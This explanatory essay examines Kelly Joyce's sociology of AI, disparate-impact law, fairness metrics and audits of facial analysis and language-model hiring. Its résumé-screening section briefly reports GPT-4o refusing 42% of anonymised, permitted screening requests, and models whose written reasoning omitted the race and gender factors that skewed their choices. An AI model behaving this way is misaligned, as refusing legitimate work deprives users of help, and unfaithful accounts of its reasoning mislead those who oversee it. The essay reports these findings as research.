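# Kelly Joyce's argument that AI harms stem from power and institutions, not only biased data

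## Kelly Joyce's research on algorithms and the call for a sociology of AI

Kelly Joyce is a sociologist at Drexel University who studies how people make and use medical and computing technologies. Since 2013 Joyce has researched algorithms, the sequences of rules computers follow to solve problems. This work has grown into a wider project that Joyce and several co-authors call the sociology of artificial intelligence (AI). Its central claim is that AI systems reproduce existing inequalities of race, gender and class, in large part because of the organizations that fund, build and buy them. On this view, correcting the data or training the engineers will not be enough to prevent this.

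Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in existing data and uses them to sort or predict new cases. A bank might train such software on its past loans and use it to predict which new applicants will repay. Researchers tend to say "machine learning" where companies say "AI". In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Requires the Guidance of Sociology*, an April 2021 Drexel news report by Storz, Joyce says that "AI" has no settled meaning and that this is part of its appeal, because promoters can attach large promises to it without evidence.

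Joyce and colleagues describe AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organizations and rules that make it work. The term is older than AI. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace it to a coal mine that researchers from Britain's Tavistock Institute visited after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were offsetting the gains. The miners had previously worked in small, stable teams, each paid by the weight of coal it dug, and took pride in beating the other teams. The new machines needed many workers at once, which broke up the teams. An engineer checking the machines would have found nothing wrong with them. Chen and Metcalf add that sociotechnical analysis complements technical testing.

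Structural inequality means lasting differences in people's chances that institutions and their rules produce, whether or not anyone intends them. Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. STS scholars study how a technology affects society, as much of sociology does, but they also study how society shapes the technology, or, as Erbay and Joyce (2025) put it in *Opening the Black Box of AI*, which values and politics go into its design.

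### From MRI scanners to algorithms

Joyce worked on the sociology of medicine before she turned to algorithms. According to her curriculum vitae on Drexel University's website, she studied anthropology at Brown University, took a doctorate in sociology at Boston College, and taught at the College of William and Mary from 2002 to 2012. Her first book, *Magnetic Appeal: MRI and the Myth of Transparency* (2008), examined magnetic resonance imaging and won a prize from the medical sociologists of the American Sociological Association. She also studied "technogenarians", older people who find their own uses for devices that were not designed with ageing bodies in mind.

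In an interview on the website STS Infrastructures, given around the start of the algorithms research, Joyce presented all of this work as a habit of questioning popular beliefs. Joyce asked whether a physical examination is really less useful than an MRI scan, whether old people are really bad with technology, and "Are algorithms really going to run our lives?" A researcher can check each belief by looking at the people and workplaces behind it.

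From 2009 to 2011 Joyce also worked at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of basic research. She directed two grant programs there, one for STS and one for ethics education in science and engineering. The ethics program later funded her study of algorithms. Joyce moved to Drexel in 2012 and ran its Center for Science, Technology and Society until 2018. In those years she also joined engineering projects as the resident social scientist, and she co-led one of them, a $1.39 million federal project on "smart" fabrics meant to prevent blood clots. She therefore has some experience of the kind of team she recommends, in which engineers and social scientists work together.

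### The Ethics of Algorithms, 2013–17

In 2013, when public debate about discriminating software was only beginning, the National Science Foundation awarded $300,000 for "The Ethics of Algorithms", a project Joyce led with Kristene Unsworth, a scholar of information policy. The award summary describes the approach as "upstream" because the project would study the people designing a system, while most writing on computer ethics dealt with the system's results. The researchers wanted to know how an engineer's own moral reasoning interacts with values that come from policies, institutions, money and culture.

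*NSF-Backed Study Investigates the Ethics of Algorithms* (Gray, 2018), another Drexel report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Joyce, Unsworth and two graduate researchers, Michael Dickard and Matthew Lesser, spent two years with three data-science labs in the Philadelphia area. They sat in on dozens of meetings, noted when and how ethical questions came up, and conducted more than 20 long interviews.

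Joyce told Gray that the engineers "love speed and modularity", the latter meaning pieces of code they can reuse. They also admired elegant code, and Joyce was struck by their creativity. They put much less value on the ability to anticipate problems with data about people. Computer scientists had not learned to deal with such problems, as many in the field acknowledged, and Joyce did not attribute their priorities to bad intentions.

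In *Engaging STEM Ethics Education*, an essay on teaching ethics in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), Joyce, Darfler and colleagues (2018) write that data teams often assumed information about people was unbiased, complete and representative. The essay uses electronic health records as its example. A doctor may enter a disease code because the insurer will reimburse it, even when the doctor suspects a different illness. Doctors also make typing mistakes. If one group of patients recovers better than another, the cause may be the treatment or the patients' income. An engineer who reads the records as a plain report of illness and cure will build these problems into the software. More data of the same kind would not help, because the problems come from how the records are made.

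In the second half of the grant, the team turned its field notes into teaching material. Engineering students had traditionally learned ethics through philosophical concepts such as beneficence, the duty to do good, and the NSF wanted material closer to daily work. Three master's students, Kendall Darfler, Dalton George and Jason Ludwig, wrote and tested six short fictional scenarios, and a computer scientist checked that the characters talked like real programmers. One scenario is about a hiring tool that screens out applicants by postal code. In several, a junior employee raises an ethical concern with a skeptical superior. Each story is followed by open-ended questions.

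The team tried the scenarios in classrooms at five universities and used 59 evaluations from students and professors to revise them. Joyce found the students generally willing to argue both sides. Ludwig had expected computer scientists to be suspicious but found "nearly the complete opposite". The Online Ethics Center of the National Academy of Engineering later posted four of the scenarios for teachers to use.

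Three labs in one metropolitan area are a small base for general claims about engineers. The labs also welcomed the researchers enthusiastically, so they may have cared more about ethics than most. Long observation was a sound way to learn what people raise in meetings when nobody has asked them about ethics. The study does not estimate how common the blind spot is across the industry, or how much harm it does compared with other causes.

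The 59 evaluations are even weaker evidence, because they record what people thought of a class and the team gathered them to improve the material. They don't show whether a student who discussed the scenario about the skeptical boss will behave differently with a real one. Gray counts it as an advantage that the discussions took place without employers, business interests and deadlines. It probably is for teaching, but the scenarios were about those same pressures.

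### From preparing engineers to changing institutions

In their 2018 essay, Joyce and colleagues mainly argue for better ethics teaching, and they had reason to think existing teaching was poor. The National Institutes of Health began requiring training in responsible research in 1989. The body that accredits engineering degrees changed its criteria in 1998 to require an understanding of ethical responsibility. The America COMPETES Act of 2007 required federal agencies to set training requirements for the students and researchers they fund. Many universities responded by subscribing to online modules, which Joyce and colleagues regard as a way to "check the ethics training box". They cite research by Laurel Smith-Doerr and others showing that stand-alone online training may even discourage scientists from discussing ethics.

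Some of the essay is about problems that no course can fix. The 2007 law covers only federally funded research, so it doesn't apply to a private company's product team. Engineers learn to give the boss or the paying customer whatever tool retrieves the most information. If the tool discriminates, the question of who is responsible comes up only after someone has noticed and sued. Local governments have to choose between buying a data product whose workings they cannot inspect and paying a person to interpret smaller data sets by hand, and the essay strongly suggests that they buy the product.

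In the interview with Gray, Joyce said that students should learn to recognize the difficulties of human data, but that it makes little sense to turn every computer scientist into a part-time sociologist. Projects should instead include people who already have that expertise, from the design stage on. Joyce complained that universities starting data science programs counted computer scientists and mathematicians as experts, but seldom social scientists.

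Joyce organized a session on AI, machine learning and inequalities for the 2020 meeting of the American Sociological Association, and an NSF supplement of $19,422 supported a Drexel event under the title "A Sociology of Artificial Intelligence". In 2021 Joyce and seven co-authors, including Smith-Doerr, published "Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence" in the journal *Socius*. Its subtitle is a call for research on "inequalities and structural change". Structural change means change to institutions, laws, funding or the division of power, rather than to individuals or products.

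The 2018 essay proposed that STS scholars act as translators, bringing social knowledge into engineering courses. The 2021 article addresses sociologists. According to Storz, it calls for research on when and how AI makes inequalities more durable, and it identifies funding sources and institutional settings as key drivers of how organizations develop and use AI. Joyce told Storz that sociologists should take "a leading role" in shaping the future of AI, and criticized the habit of responding to inequality with sensitivity training for individuals.

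This was mainly a change of emphasis. The 2013 grant was already meant to support research on institutional and economic pressures as well as personal ethics, and in 2021 Joyce and her coauthors still worried that the United States was speeding up AI development without speeding up the training that ethical technology requires. Throughout the period, Joyce held that data about people mean little without their context and that social scientists should take part while a system is being designed. In 2018 she expected the remedy to come from the classroom and the project team, but by 2021 she thought the institutions themselves had to change.

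The same eight authors wrote *Five Big Ideas About AI* (Steve Hoffman, Joyce and colleagues, 2022) for general readers in the sociology magazine *Contexts*. In the article, they describe what they consider distinctive about the new field, including its attention to structural and intersectional inequalities. Intersectionality is the idea that race, gender and class act together, so their effects cannot be understood separately. For instance, a system might treat white women and Black men tolerably well but still fail Black women.

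Two years later, Joyce and Taylor Cruz, a co-author of both earlier articles, edited a special collection of research for *Socius*. Their introduction, *A Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (Joyce and Cruz 2024), sets out three tasks for sociologists. The first is to examine the hype around AI, how its makers promote it, and why organizations adopt it. The second is to study empirically, in actual settings, how AI and social life shape each other. The third is to identify structural changes that would make AI more equitable. Joyce and Cruz also call for new research methods, because many AI platforms are spread over many places and sociologists cannot study them by observing a single site.

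The contents list posted by ASA SKAT, the American Sociological Association's section on science, knowledge and technology, includes articles on the ethics of AI in digital psychiatry, on machine-learning research for health care, and on facial recognition and generative AI as tools for sociologists. One article bears directly on the third task. In it, Law and McCall (2024) contrast safety-based and equity-based approaches to governing AI, and argue that the safety-based approach predominates but is inadequate.

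### Engineers again, in 2025

Joyce's next study of AI returned to engineers and did not directly address the third task, which is the hardest. Borabay Erbay, a sociologist at İzmir University of Economics in Turkey, interviewed 20 software engineers in the northeastern United States who build programs that compose music. Erbay drafted the article, and Joyce helped design the study and interpret the results. Erbay obtained ethics approval in December 2023, so the answers about coding tools reflect an early stage of their use.

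Fourteen of the 20 participants gave a technical answer when asked what algorithmic bias is. They said the program deviates from what its maker expects, and so becomes slower or less accurate. When Erbay pressed participants about inequality in training data, they said that unbiased data cannot exist because data come from humans, and they regarded the matter as outside their job. None knew who had made the datasets they used, the most popular of which was a collection of about 177,000 digital music files. All 20 used ChatGPT to find errors in their code, and 15 began projects with it. They usually did so to save time, and one company owner described the industry as a race.

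Joyce had heard something similar in the Philadelphia labs, but the explanation is now broader. Erbay and Joyce conclude that bias arises from the way engineers, tools and ready-made datasets combine under pressure for efficiency and profit, not solely from engineers' own cultural and political leanings. All the participants said their programs handled Western music best, which Erbay and Joyce attribute to capitalism and Western imperialism.

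The interviews support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They show engineers working under time pressure with data that other people chose. One participant also gave a plainer explanation, that non-Western music is lacking because its small intervals are hard to annotate and somebody would have to do the work. A sociologist can fairly answer that who pays for this work is an economic question, but 20 interviews cannot establish how much of the gap is due to imperialism and how much to the difficulty of the notation. Fifteen of the 20 participants were academics, and a poor tune harms a listener much less than a wrong decision harms a patient or a job applicant. As in Philadelphia, the interviews covered people who write the software but not the organizations that pay for it.

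## How Joyce says AI reproduces inequality

No single text by Joyce sets out the whole argument. Its parts appear in Joyce's remarks to Storz, the 2018 essay on ethics teaching, and work with co-authors. This section arranges them into five claims, which shift the explanation for inequality from the data toward the organizations that use them.

Joyce told Storz that engineers may not realize that "data about X" can also be data about Y. Because of segregation, a US ZIP code is a proxy for race and class, meaning that it carries information about them. An engineer may treat it as a neutral fact about an address. Joyce's other examples are health records and the location of highways.

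In Joyce's account, AI systems use machine learning to find correlations in these records of the past between vulnerable groups and their life chances. The systems "accept these correlations as causation" and base decisions on them, so they "replicate the durable inequalities that exist in a particular social world".

People make choices throughout this process. Susan Bell, a Drexel sociologist and one of Joyce's co-authors, gave Storz the example of Google's search engine. Google's workers decide what to label as sexist or racist, and those labels train the system. Bell argues that these decisions reflect the racism and sexism of the wider society. Google had blamed users for offensive results, but Bell attributed them to the "input".

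The fourth claim is that employers, customers and funders decide what engineers build and what organizations buy. An engineer who notices a problem usually cannot decide whether the product goes ahead.

Joyce concludes that remedies aimed at individual bias do not remove the cause. She traces these remedies to political liberalism, in which people expect to create a fairer future by making and choosing better products, practices and representatives. She says tech industry engineers and ethicists think the same way when they focus on removing personal bias and improving sensitivity training. If Joyce is right, a less prejudiced engineer with the same boss and assignment would build much the same thing.

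### A hiring tool, with numbers

"An Algorithm Discriminates", one of the teaching scenarios from the Ethics of Algorithms study, shows how these claims connect. An employer wants software to identify the applicants most likely to stay in the job. The developer discovers that ZIP code predicts this and labels people from more distant areas "non-recommended candidates". She may not know that these areas tend to be lower-income African American and Latino neighborhoods. Joyce and colleagues ask whether the developer is culpable or acted in good faith by delivering what her boss requested.

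The essay gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A live near the job, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. If the software recommends only people who live nearby, group B's selection rate is 0.375 times group A's, even though the software uses no data on race. Distance may also predict who stays in the job. Suppose 90% of nearby hires and 60% of distant ones stay for at least a year, in both groups. The rule then turns away 54 people who would have stayed, 42 of them in group B.

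The developer could delete the postal code. Suppose that nothing else in the data reveals distance and that the employer fills the same 110 jobs at random. The employer could also make the job easier to reach with a shuttle bus, different shifts or a second site, raising the share of distant workers who stay from 60% to 85%.

| What the employer does (invented figures) | Hired from A | Hired from B | Still in the job after a year |
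|---|---|---|---|
| Hires only nearby applicants | 80 | 30 | 99 (72 from A, 27 from B) |
| Deletes the postal code | 55 | 55 | 84 (46 from A, 38 from B) |
| Deletes the postal code and makes the job easier to reach | 55 | 55 | 97 (49 from A, 48 from B) |

Deleting the postal code gets group B 25 more jobs, and 11 more of its members are still employed a year later. But the commute is as long as before, so 17 of the 55 people hired from group B leave, compared with 9 from group A. Part of the inequality has moved from hiring to resignation. The employer also loses 15 more workers than under the old rule, which gives it a reason to return to that rule. In practice, deletion may achieve less, because a model can often infer distance from other proxies, such as the location of an applicant's last job.

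Changing the job keeps almost as many workers as the original rule, with equal hiring from both groups. However, the developer cannot arrange a bus, and someone has to pay for it. The result also depends heavily on the 85% figure. If the bus raised it only to 65%, about 87 workers would remain, hardly more than with deletion alone. The example supports Joyce's claim that the organization controls the more complete remedy, but an employer would have to test whether that remedy works.

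### Disparate impact and US law in 2026

Joyce and colleagues write that the developer violated the disparate impact principle of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII, the Act's employment section, to include this principle. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with job performance. Congress added the principle to the statute in 1991. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and 0.375 is far below that.

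A low ratio is not illegal by itself, though. The National Women's Law Center's primer *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) explains the three stages of a case. Workers must first show that a particular practice causes a significant difference between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example by showing that it predicts who will perform well. If that defense succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that a different practice would meet the employer's needs with less harm.

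In the invented case, the employer would cite the 90% and 60% figures, and the applicants would cite the bus. The 2018 essay therefore concludes too quickly. Title VII also applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs, so the case would be against the company rather than the programmer. At the last stage, a court can already consider the kind of organizational change Joyce favors.

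The federal government has largely stopped using this law. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that its guidelines are unconstitutional. In the office's view, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, while workers must prove that the practice itself, "not external factors", caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists.

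The distance rule would easily pass the first of these tests. On causation, the employer could use the sociologist's explanation as a defense, arguing that residential segregation produced the gap. The bus might fail as an alternative because the employer would keep 97 workers with it instead of 99.

The Office of Legal Counsel bases its position on a serious concern that employers who fear liability may start to make decisions based on race, since nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful discrimination. The Office adds that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer could run the bus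 to keep its staff but not to hire more people from group B.

The opinion does not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that people can still bring private and state-law claims. The National Women's Law Center, which opposes the opinion, says that it binds only executive agencies and that employers who follow it do so at their own risk. The Center also lists AI résumé reviews and limits on commuting distance among the barriers that now keep qualified people out of jobs, so the 2018 scenario is plausible.

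Federal agencies have continued to withdraw from enforcement. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose that employers no longer report the demographics of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. By October it had sent its plan to rescind the hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Enforcement now rests mainly with states and private plaintiffs. Rejected applicants have difficulty bringing such cases because they seldom know that software counted the distance to their homes against them, let alone how it treated other applicants.

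### Ethics as principle and personal conscience

Several sociologists share Joyce's doubts about treating ethics as a matter of an engineer's principles or conscience. Mira Vale, who wrote the article on digital psychiatry in Joyce and Cruz's 2024 collection, argues in *Building the Moral Infrastructure of Mental Health AI* (2026) that the standards now forming in that field "will not always look like decisions". Developers are settling what counts as consent to continuous monitoring, or as privacy when ordinary smartphone data might forecast a relapse. They often do so without naming the decision, so an engineer may not notice that there is a choice to consult her conscience about, and Vale thinks nobody will be able to revisit it later.

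Shira Zilberstein, another contributor to the collection, studies laboratories that develop machine learning for health care. Harvard's graduate school, GSAS, recounts one of her examples, in which a bioengineering student presented a model that predicted treatment options in an intensive care unit, partly from prescriptions for stool softeners. A clinician at the presentation explained that doctors often issue a standing order for them because so many medications cause constipation. The prescription was therefore little evidence about the individual patient. Spotting the error took knowledge of hospital routine, which a principle such as beneficence does not provide. Zilberstein says that bias enters the models because so few clinicians help develop them. The example fits poorly with the wider argument, since one clinician caught the mistake at one meeting without any institution having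 to change. Anyone offering an organizational explanation would have to show why so few clinicians take part, for instance because nobody pays for their time.

Gallistl, Berridge and colleagues (2025), in *The AI-aging-enterprise*, make a stronger case for looking beyond the individual. They borrow the term "microfication" for studying the immediate questions of daily life while ignoring the conditions that produce them. They argue that researchers studying AI and older people ask whether a person consents to a device or an app, but seldom ask who profits from it or whether the person could refuse it and still get care from a human being. Consent means little if a care provider has already replaced its staff with software.

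Gallistl and colleagues also cite an investigation by the news site STAT into a subsidiary of the largest US health insurer. Internal documents showed that the subsidiary required employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the number of days an algorithm had projected, regardless of Medicare's coverage rules. The case shows how an employer's rule can matter more than the model. Neither patients' consent nor sensitivity training for the programmers would have changed the target. The harm also doesn't depend on biased data, because a prediction that is right on average can still harm a patient who needs another week if the company forbids its staff to depart from it. The article is theoretical and contains no new data, however, and the claims in the class action that followed the investigation are so far only allegations.

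### Prediction, causation and expertise

Taken literally, Joyce's statement that AI systems accept correlations as causation is wrong, because a model can predict well without any assumption about causes. The hiring software needs no information about why distant workers leave, as long as they are likely to keep leaving.

Joyce's claim about correlation and cause works better as a claim about how organizations use predictions. An employer who screens out distant applicants treats the commute as a fixed fact about them, although the employer could change the shifts. Causation matters when someone chooses an intervention. If distant workers leave because of the journey, a bus will help, but if they leave because of low pay, it will not. Similarly, using health records to recommend a treatment to everyone confuses correlation with cause if the patients' income explains the recoveries, and Joyce's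 warning is sound in such cases.

Restated this way, the claim no longer implies that prediction must reproduce the past. The employer could use the same software to find the workers most likely to leave and offer them a seat on the bus. This strengthens Joyce's emphasis on organizations, since the employer decides how to use the prediction, but it weakens the idea that AI systems replicate inequality by their nature.

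Bell's point about human choices also needs to be narrower. People do decide what to collect, label and predict, but this doesn't show which decision caused a given harm. If a bad label caused it, a technical remedy such as better labels may solve the problem. The conclusion about individual bias is also safe only in its moderate form. A remedy can do considerable good without removing the cause, as the 25 extra jobs for group B show.

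Joyce's proposals to put social scientists on design teams and give sociologists a leading role rely heavily on expertise. A sociologist on the hiring project could have told the developer what ZIP codes reveal about race, but she could not have ordered the bus, and the employer could have ignored her advice. Gallistl and colleagues similarly warn that inviting older people to help design technology can overlook the imbalance of power between them and the companies. Advice shifts power only if the adviser can delay a purchase, publish an objection or appeal to someone outside the company. Sociologists also have a professional interest in concluding that projects need more sociologists, although that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

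### How specific the proposals for structural change are

The policy article in the 2024 collection, by Tina Law and Leslie McCall, compares two approaches to governing AI, according to a summary by the Stone Center (2024), where McCall is associate director. The safety-based approach aims to manage risks efficiently and mainly addresses organizations that develop AI. Its main document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. The equity-based approach, which rests on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, aims to protect rights and addresses organizations in every sector.

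It matters for Joyce's argument whom a rule covers. A rule for developers would cover the company that wrote the hiring software, while a rule for organizations across sectors would also cover the employer that chose what the software should predict. Law and McCall object that the safety-based approach underestimates AI's effects on equity, defers to technology companies, and does little to check their power.

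They mostly propose research. Sociologists should first examine how technology companies influence AI policy debates, then organize their work around four questions: how AI interacts with social structure, how different groups define and argue for equity, how public information differs from proprietary data, and how AI governance could expand democratic participation. The answers might well lead to laws, but the agenda does not say which law Congress should pass or which agency should enforce it. Its policy background has also dated quickly. The Blueprint was never binding, and President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that both approaches had drawn on when he returned to office in January 2025.

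Joyce and Cruz likewise leave sociologists to identify the structural changes. Gallistl and colleagues more concretely call for a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, at least for the kind of insurance coverage decisions STAT investigated. If that right extended to hiring, a rejected applicant could learn that distance had counted against her, and perhaps sue, but the right would not require the employer to change the shifts or pay for a bus.

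## What technical fairness methods can and cannot do

Computer scientists who study fairness usually start with a difference between groups in one system's decisions, which is a narrower problem than Joyce's. Because they define the difference exactly, they can measure it, look for its source and often reduce it, which is much harder to do when a prejudiced manager makes the decisions.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A manager accused of discrimination may lie or may not know why she preferred one applicant, and no court can make her decide again with a different name on the résumé. An investigator can run that test on a model, and can also check which data it learned from and which outcome its makers chose for it to predict (its target variable). The paper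 cites a study of pretrial release in New York in which an algorithm could, in principle, have let judges jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that investigating a model almost certainly costs less than investigating human decision-makers. Economists once sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies to measure how much employers favored White-sounding names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested each of 14 AI models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants.

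These advantages depend on rules, however. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store their training data and make their models available for experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

### Two measures and three kinds of fix

Statistical parity requires that the same share of each group receive the favorable decision. The distance rule in the invented hiring example fails this requirement because it hires 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider statistical parity seriously flawed. An employer could satisfy it while choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. Statistical parity also rules out a perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in the outcome.

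They propose equalized odds instead, which requires the employer to hire the same share of each group among applicants who would stay in the job, and likewise among those who would leave. The distance rule fails this test too. It hires 72 of the 84 people in group A who would stay (86%), but only 27 of the 69 such people in group B (39%). Yet it satisfies predictive parity, which requires a positive prediction to be equally reliable for each group. In both groups, 90% of the people it hires stay.

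A technical fairness fix is a change to the data, model or decision threshold meant to reduce measured differences between groups. Before training, developers can rebalance the data, as Amsterdam did with a model for screening welfare applications, or remove information about group membership. During training, they can penalize the model for group differences as well as for errors, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate. After training, they can change how the model's scores are turned into decisions without changing the model itself.

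Hardt and colleagues developed the last method, which sets a different cutoff for each group and, where that is not enough, makes some decisions at random. An organization needs only past scores, outcomes and group membership to use it, so it can correct a product whose code it cannot see. But since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, which largely rules out this method in hiring.

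### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable White defendants to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that one followed from the other. Her relation is:

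FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

Suppose TPR and PPV are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

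| Invented figures | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although flags are correct equally often in both groups and the model finds the same share of people with the outcome. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 5% at the same PPV would mean missing 400 of its 500 people with the outcome. Wrongly flagging 120 more people in the second group would instead make both false positive rates 20%, but only half of the second group's flags would then be correct. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

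In the Florida data on COMPAS, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If a high score was to mean the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable. The equation does not determine which measure should take priority, and Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge may care more about how likely a high-scoring defendant is to reoffend.

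The equation also takes the base rates as given. Chouldechova points out that the data record who was caught rather than who offended. In the figures she cites, US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly reflect policing. Hardt and colleagues prove that tests based only on predictions, outcomes and group membership cannot distinguish between situations with different underlying causes, so more statistics of this kind cannot separate differences in policing from differences in offending.

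In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) argue that a program that uses past crime records to direct police patrols is less fair than one that responds to footage from evenly spaced cameras, even if both have the same false positive rate. They expect that old crime records would lose much of their predictive value in a society without segregation and disinvestment, while footage of a crime would remain good evidence. This test makes Joyce's concern with the origins of data more precise, but it relies on a just society that nobody can observe.

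### Facial analysis after "Gender Shades"

In their 2018 audit "Gender Shades", the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and published the results in 2019.

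| Program | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Engineers had therefore removed most of a large disparity at two of the companies, and half of it at the third, without wider social reform. The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that outside pressure from public embarrassment, and not just general technical progress, led the three original companies to improve their systems.

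The gender test also provides little evidence about other uses. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested programs that match faces to identities. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, depending on the program, though some of the most accurate had much smaller gaps. Better accuracy would reduce false matches, but police could still use a program that is equally accurate for all racial groups more in one neighborhood than another.

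### Language models that screen applicants

Recent audits of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicate Joyce's claim that AI replicates existing inequalities. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose applicants with White-sounding names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than identical applicants with Black-sounding names. The gap among human employers had been 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models tested, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies changed the later stages of training, which adjust a model's behavior, but they did not test this.

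In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed models not to discriminate between job candidates by race or gender, which worked well in simple tests. But when they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

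Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity for each group, treated the difference between the averages as the direction representing race or gender, and shifted the activity for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction. This usually reduced the gap to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%. Three of the four edited models lost about a point or less on a general knowledge test, and the fourth lost 3.7 points.

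This repair requires access to a model's internals, which most employers who rent a model from its developer don't have. They can remove names from résumés instead. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that five models rated Japanese résumés an average of 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale when the name was a woman's. Telling the models to ignore gender barely helped, while removing the name almost eliminated the effect. But when names were removed, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

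With newer models, chance may affect who gets shortlisted more than bias does. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, found no statistically significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores given by GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. But when they ran the same résumés again, on average 30% of Luna's usual top five and 18% of Sol's dropped off the shortlist. Auditors who run a model only once could mistake this random variation for bias, or miss a real bias because of it.

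A model trained on the records of an unequal society therefore does not have to keep that society's hiring preferences, and its developers can change or even reverse them. But most of these tests change only the name or another personal detail on the résumé. The distance rule would pass them perfectly, because changing an applicant's name does not change the address, yet it would still hire far fewer people from group B. The tests detect unequal treatment of otherwise identical applicants, whereas Joyce is mainly concerned with why applicants' circumstances differ.

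### Computer scientists who measure structure

Some computer scientists share that concern. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that the field pays too much attention to traits such as race and sex. They want it to measure social determinants as well, which are conditions of a place or institution that affect everyone there, such as school funding or air quality. A ZIP code doesn't count as a social determinant because, unlike the schools inside it, it isn't something a government can improve.

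Tang and colleagues' first study is a mathematical model of college admissions with a rich and a poor region. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, and academic preparation depends only on the region. The college reserves extra places for minority applicants. The study proves that majority applicants from the poor region then need a higher score to get in than minority applicants from the rich one, unless the gap in preparation between the regions is large enough. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college reserves 30 of its 100 places for them, instead of the proportional 20. Majority applicants from the poor region then need the higher score if, at every score cutoff, applicants from the rich region are less than 1.71 times as likely to meet it as those from the poor region.

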